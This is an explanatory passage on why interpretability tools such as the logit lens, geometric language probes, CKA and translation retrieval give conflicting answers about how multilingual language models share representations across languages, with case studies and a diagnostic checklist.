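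Shani and Basirat calculated a dominance score for each language, which is the average probability a probe gave it on words from the other eight. The scores were close to zero in the first and last layers and mostly around 0.1 in the middle ones. They interpret this as weak dominance, with each language taking over about a tenth of the other languages' words. But if the nine languages were so thoroughly mixed that the probe couldn't tell them apart, it would give each a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11. Scores around 0.1 therefore fit their view that the middle layers share representations, but are poor evidence that languages hardly influence one another there.

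The probe's top-ranked language is better evidence against an English pivot. In the middle layers, English ranked first for at most 5 per cent of any other language's words in either model, although it makes up about 30 per cent of BLOOM's training text. Hindi and French ranked first far more often. In BLOOM, Hindi ranked first for about 27 per cent of English words, and French for a similar share.

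Hindi is not the main training language of either model, so its pull is probably an artefact. Shani and Basirat suggest that it comes from Hindi's distinctive punctuation and the way tokenisers split its script into long sequences. A widely spread Gaussian, as in the invented example, could also cause it. Shani and Basirat also found that the words most firmly assigned to a foreign language were mainly punctuation and names. The French and English nouns among them were mostly loanwords such as *club* and related words such as *decade* and *décennie*, so the probe responds partly to spelling.

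The probe also has a less obvious weakness that could hide a real pivot. The French Gaussian at layer 15 describes French states as they are at that layer, even if the model has already made them resemble English ones. If a model converted French almost completely into English, the states for the two languages might differ in only one coordinate, with a mean of 0 for English, a mean of 1 for French and a standard deviation of 0.2. The probe would still assign a typical French state to French with a probability above 99.99 per cent, because that one difference is enough to separate the two languages.

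### Compatible answers from one state

The logit lens and the geometric probe can give different answers about the same state and both be right. In the earlier invented example, the unembedding row for *flower* was (1, −1) and the row for 花 was (0.6, 1). Suppose Chinese text produces the middle-layer state (4, 0.5), and the second coordinate is typically 0.5 for Chinese text and −0.5 for English text. The logits are 3.5 for *flower* and 2.9 for 花, so the logit lens makes *flower* about 1.8 times as probable as 花. The geometric probe uses the second coordinate to classify the state as Chinese. A tuned lens could also learn to use that coordinate and decode the state as 花.

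The tools agree more on some models than on others. The table gives the geometric probe's results for four models, which Bayazit and colleagues ordered by accuracy on exam questions in 44 languages. Confidence is the probability of the top-ranked language, and a pivot is a case where that language differs from the prompt's.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence across layers | Pivots |
|---|---|---|---|
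| Llama-2-7B | 27.7 | drops near the start, then recovers | to English and other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | high almost throughout | few confident ones |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1 | drops near the start, then recovers | a temporary rise towards English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1 | low until the late layers | almost all to languages other than English |

The results conflict most clearly for OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English. The geometric probe separates its languages at nearly every layer, as if the model processed each one separately, while decoded continuations show a moderate number of confident pivots. Even the geometric probe found a phase that leaned towards English in Aya-23, the reverse of what the model's balanced training might suggest.

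Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, with 21 candidate languages. In OLMo-2, the geometric probe gave confident results from the earliest checkpoint, but the decoded language became clear only over the first 20 to 30 per cent of training. In Apertus, both changed sharply between about 20 and 40 per cent of training. The two methods seldom ranked the same language first at any stage, and they agreed least in Apertus.

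Low agreement can be misleading when both methods spread probability almost evenly across languages, because the top language is then almost arbitrary. That doesn't explain the low agreement in the late layers of Apertus, where confidence reached about 0.9 after the sharp change. Errors by the language identifier could account for some of the remaining disagreement, since short decoded fragments are hard to classify.

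The conflict persisted under several other changes. Changing the subject of the questions made little difference, and instruction tuning didn't systematically shift the results towards English, although the researchers had expected it to. Adding candidate languages lowered confidence and raised the pivot rate, as expected when the same probability is spread over more options.

Bayazit and colleagues write that without a ground truth, their work "cannot adjudicate" between the probes, and they ran no interventions. Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to reproduce a model's feed-forward steps with a small number of interpretable features, and found a shared space in the middle layers whatever the proportion of English in the training data. This finding doesn't settle the disagreement either, because a shared space is compatible with both probes' results.

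### Multilingual BERT: diverging or converging?

Researchers found the cause of the second conflict. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) concluded that mBERT represents languages separately rather than in an interlingua, or common code. They gave the model 15,000 sentence pairs from XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. They then used PWCCA to compare the model's states across languages at the special marker that opens each input. Similarity to English was highest in the first layers and fell steadily with depth, except for a jump at the last layer.

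In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite of what Singh and colleagues had found in the same family of models. They averaged the states of all tokens except the special markers, then applied CKA to the averages. For English and Russian, the score rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. They noted the conflict but left it for later work, remarking only that Singh and colleagues had studied a more "high-level" task.

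The CKA results in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) show that models can represent parallel sentences similarly, but not that similarity rises towards the middle layers. The first few layers were the most similar, and the results come from monolingual and bilingual models trained for the study, not from mBERT. Later papers also cite the study as evidence that languages converge before they diverge, but its CKA results are less direct evidence than those citations suggest.

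In 2021, Del and Fishel reproduced both patterns on one dataset, using 10,000 XNLI examples for each pairing of English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish or French. They then tried every combination of two pooling methods and three similarity indices. The table shows how similarity changed from early to deeper layers.

| Pooling | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the opening marker | falls | rises | rises |
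| Average over tokens | rises slightly | rises | rises |

Of the six combinations, only the one that Singh and colleagues used produces divergence. Changing either the pooling or the index reverses the result, so the divergence requires both choices together. This explains an apparent inconsistency in Del and Fishel's 2022 paper, which attributes the divergence to the pooling in one place and to the index in another. The type of text does not explain the difference, because all six results come from XNLI sentences.

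The five combinations that agree could still be wrong, because CKA and SVCCA could share a bias. The stronger argument for them is that, in the first five layers, the cosine between the marker's states for two sentences was close to 1 whether or not the sentences were translations. When Del and Fishel used the marker to find translations among 10,000 candidates, it almost never succeeded at layers 0 to 4. It did better in the later layers, but average pooling was still about 30 percentage points ahead.

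The high similarity that Singh and colleagues measured in the early layers may therefore have little to do with the meaning of whole sentences. Before the first layer, the marker's vector is the same for every input. At first it may pick up only faint traces of features such as length or punctuation, which translations tend to share. PWCCA could detect these traces even if they account for little of the variance, while CKA would mostly miss them. Del and Fishel did not test this explanation, but it would account for the failure of that combination.

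Muller and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on a similarity index. They replaced the weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, fine-tuned the whole model to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and tested it on English and other languages. Randomising layers 1 and 2 lowered the English score by 1.0 point and the average for the other languages by 15.8 points. Randomising layers 11 and 12 lowered the English score by 0.1 points and raised the average for the other languages by 1.0.

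The large loss from randomising the first layers is ambiguous. Fine-tuning on English can retrain those layers for English but does not train them on Russian or Arabic, so they would fail on those languages even if mBERT processed each language separately. The result for the last layers is more informative because they relearned their task from English alone and still worked on other languages, so the states that reached them must have been usable across languages. If the languages had moved into unrelated regions by layer 10, transfer to other languages should have failed.

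Clustering by family is also compatible with a shared space, since related languages can be closer to each other than to the rest without any of them being isolated. Singh and colleagues interpreted their family tree of languages as a sign that mBERT partitions its representations, but Del and Fishel obtained a similar tree from CKA with average pooling, at the layers where most languages were most alike. However, across 378 language pairs, Hindi and Urdu were clear outliers, and Swahili and Thai were to some extent, so a result for English and French may not hold for every language in a model.

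### Near-zero CKA in XLM-Normformer

Average pooling combined with CKA gave sensible results on mBERT but failed badly on a model that Del and Fishel trained a year later. They trained three versions of XLM-R on the same 50 million sentences in English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in where the network normalises its hidden states, and one of them, XLM-Normformer, has extra normalisation steps inside each layer.

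In the other two versions, CKA between languages was fairly high at every layer. In XLM-Normformer, it rose over the first few layers, then dropped abruptly and stayed around zero from layer 6 to layer 12. A second copy, trained from a different random starting point, gave the same result. A researcher with only these scores would conclude that the upper half of the network processes each language separately.

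Three other measurements contradict this conclusion:

- At layers 6 to 12, more than half of the English sentences retrieved their French translation from 10,000 candidates.
- PWCCA and SVCCA were about 0.5 to 0.8 at the same layers.
- After fine-tuning on XNLI in English only, the model's accuracy was 0.79 in English, 0.72 in French and 0.71 in Bulgarian, within 0.02 of the other two versions in each language.

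Retrieval contradicts CKA most directly because it used the same averaged vectors. The transfer result contradicts it less directly, because the XNLI classifier uses the last layer's state at the opening marker rather than an average over tokens. After fine-tuning, CKA scored these marker states as similar across languages, but the averaged states at layers 6 to 11 still scored badly. Transfer therefore shows that the languages were compatible in the states the classifier used, but not that those averaged states were equally compatible.

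Del and Fishel suspect that CKA's low scores come from its weighting by eigenvalues, the normalisation in its denominator, or both, but they did not isolate the cause. PWCCA, SVCCA and average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) all stayed high, which narrows down the cause because all three are less sensitive than CKA to a direction with very large variance. If such a direction is unrelated between the languages, it can push CKA to zero while the other measures still reflect substantial agreement in other directions.

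That direction cannot have dominated every sentence in both languages, or it would have ruined retrieval too. It might have been extreme in only a few sentences, as in the earlier example with one outlier in each language. Or it might have been large in English and almost constant in the other languages, which would add nearly the same amount to every candidate's score and leave the ranking intact. Removing the few sentences with the longest centred vectors should restore CKA in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, one eigenvalue should account for nearly all of the English variance but not of the French.

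CKA behaved normally in the two sister models, so it is still useful despite this failure, but any score near zero is worth confirming with a measure that weights variance differently.

### Predicting transfer between African languages

A similarity measure can also fail to predict where a skill learned in one language will work in another, which is what many researchers use it for. Idris and colleagues tested this with three encoders for African languages: AfriBERTa, AfroXLM-R and Serengeti. They fine-tuned each model on one language and tested it on another, without any training in the second. The tasks were recognising names, labelling parts of speech and classifying the sentiment of tweets. Twelve languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, gave 272 combinations of task, source language and target language, or 816 runs across the three models.

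They also computed five similarity measures for every pair of languages, using averaged last-layer states from FLORES-200 sentences. They then correlated each measure with transfer performance, separately for each model and task. The first three columns below are for name recognition, and the last is the average over all nine combinations of model and task.

| Measure | AfriBERTa | AfroXLM-R | Serengeti | Average of all nine |
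|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine gap | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| P@1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| CKA | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

P@1 had a significant correlation in seven of the nine combinations and CKA in two, both of which used Serengeti. The language pairs are all drawn from the same 12 languages, so they are not independent and the tests probably overstate significance. Idris and colleagues also ran each fine-tuning only once. Neither problem explains the gap between P@1 and CKA, because both measures were tested on the same runs.

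One possible explanation is that CKA gives a pair of languages the same score in both directions, while transfer may work better from Swahili to Zulu than from Zulu to Swahili. Idris and colleagues suggest testing directional versions of CKA. But the cosine gap is also the same in both directions, and it predicted transfer as well as P@1 did.

A more plausible explanation is that a classifier trained on Swahili works on Zulu only if the two languages' states match in their coordinates. The cosine gap and P@1 depend on that match, but CKA does not. The choice of layer may also matter, because models of this kind usually become more language-specific towards the output. Muller and colleagues averaged CKA over all layers of mBERT and found that its correlation with the loss in transfer was 0.76 for grammatical analysis and 0.47 for named-entity recognition. The African results therefore show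 only that last-layer CKA is a poor predictor in these models.

Idris and colleagues found a second conflict, this time between results from the same measure. On name recognition, the cosine gap correlated positively with transfer in each of the three models, as the table shows. When they combined all 396 results, the correlation became −0.18. A reader who saw only the combined figure would conclude that better-aligned languages transfer worse.

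The reversal comes from differences between the models:

| Model | Average cosine gap | Average score on name recognition |
|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 |

AfriBERTa has by far the largest gaps and the worst transfer. Gap and transfer are positively related within each model, but this difference between models reverses the relationship when the data are combined, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Because a narrower cone of states shrinks the gap, 0.035 in AfriBERTa does not necessarily mean more sharing than 0.004 in Serengeti. Idris and colleagues report the reversal for the cosine gap on this one task, but not for P@1 or CKA.

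The same caution applies to their conclusion that the cosine gap and P@1 capture complementary information. The evidence is a correlation of only 0.20 between the two, but they calculated it across all three models together, so differences in scale between the models could obscure a closer relationship within each.

Even the better measures may predict transfer for indirect reasons. Distance between languages in the family tree predicted transfer about as well in several cases. For part-of-speech tagging in AfroXLM-R, its correlation with transfer was 0.65 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 for the cosine gap. How well the cosine gap predicted transfer also depended on the training data. AfriBERTa's training text included only six of the 12 languages, and the correlation was higher for those six (0.68) than for the rest (0.44). In AfroXLM-R, the correlation for languages absent from its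 training text was only 0.09.

The measures are still useful for choosing a source language. With AfriBERTa, the source with the largest cosine gap was the best choice for name recognition half the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random pick. The results for sentiment were much weaker, but the researchers had only 30 pairs for each model and compared formal sentences with tweets.

### What each tool can miss

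In the table, a false positive means that a tool indicates a pivot or sharing that the model does not have, and a false negative means that it misses a pivot or sharing that the model does have. For the tuned lens and the geometric probe, the entries concern the language that the tool identifies.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it ignores | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
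| Logit lens | Which token would the model's own read-out produce from this state? | Content that barely affects the logits | English words from a language-neutral state | A meaning stored in a form that the read-out cannot decode |
| Tuned lens | Which output can an affine map recover from this state? | The form that the information has now | The target language before the model has prepared it | An English step that the map has learned to skip |
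| Geometric language probe | Which language's typical states does this one resemble? | Which words the state would produce | A pull towards a language with widely spread states, or through shared names and punctuation | A pivot masked by a small trace of the input language |
| CKA | Do two languages arrange the same sentences alike? | Rotation, constant offsets and low-variance features | A high score from topic, sentence length or too few sentences | A score near zero because of outliers or one huge direction |
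| mKNN | Do sentences have the same neighbours in both languages? | Exact distances, rotation and position | Agreement on topic alone | Several versions of each sentence in one language only |
| Translation retrieval | Is a sentence's translation the closest candidate? | How much of each state is specific to one language | Matches on names and numbers | Hubs and near-duplicate sentences |

### Diagnosing a disagreement

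The following steps start with the explanations that are easiest to check. Most of the steps need only stored hidden states, and a researcher can stop as soon as the conflict disappears.

1. **Check that both results describe the same thing.** Record the model version, layer, token position, sentences and pooling method behind each one. The XNLI classifier for XLM-Normformer read a marker, while CKA compared averages, so those two results were never in direct conflict. If the details differ, run both tools on one set of stored states.

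2. **Change one choice at a time, then try the combinations.** For similarity scores, this means a grid of pooling methods and indices like the one for mBERT. Changing both at once would have reversed the mBERT result without revealing that either change was enough.

3. **Test whether each tool can detect a known relationship.** *ContraSim* (2023) describes a suitable test for similarity indices: an index should rate a batch of sentences as more similar to its translations than to ten random batches. For a geometric probe, use sentences that played no part in fitting it and report how often it identifies the input language at each layer. For a lens, check its fit in every language.

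4. **Compare each score with its null baseline.** Shuffle the translations for CKA and mKNN, and use unrelated words of similar frequency for a lens. For a probe with nine candidate languages, the score to beat is 0.11. Two tools that seem to disagree may both be at chance.

5. **Look for a few items that control the result.** Recompute the scores without the sentences that have the longest centred vectors, and report the share of variance in the largest direction for each language separately. Remove punctuation, names and shared spellings from the input to a geometric probe.

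6. **Separate the groups before combining them.** Calculate correlations within each model, and compare results by layer and by language. If the sign changes when the groups are combined, report the separate figures.

7. **Ask whether both results could be true.** An English reading from the logit lens is compatible with a geometric match to Chinese, and a high CKA is compatible with failed retrieval. In such cases, replace the broad claim with two narrower ones, for example that the state lies closest to English words but keeps a trace of its input language.

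8. **Intervene if the remaining dispute is about what the model uses.** Choose a change for which the two explanations predict different outputs. If the geometric probe separates Chinese from English along one direction, for instance, remove that direction in the middle layers and observe whether the language of the answer changes, with a random direction of the same size as a control.
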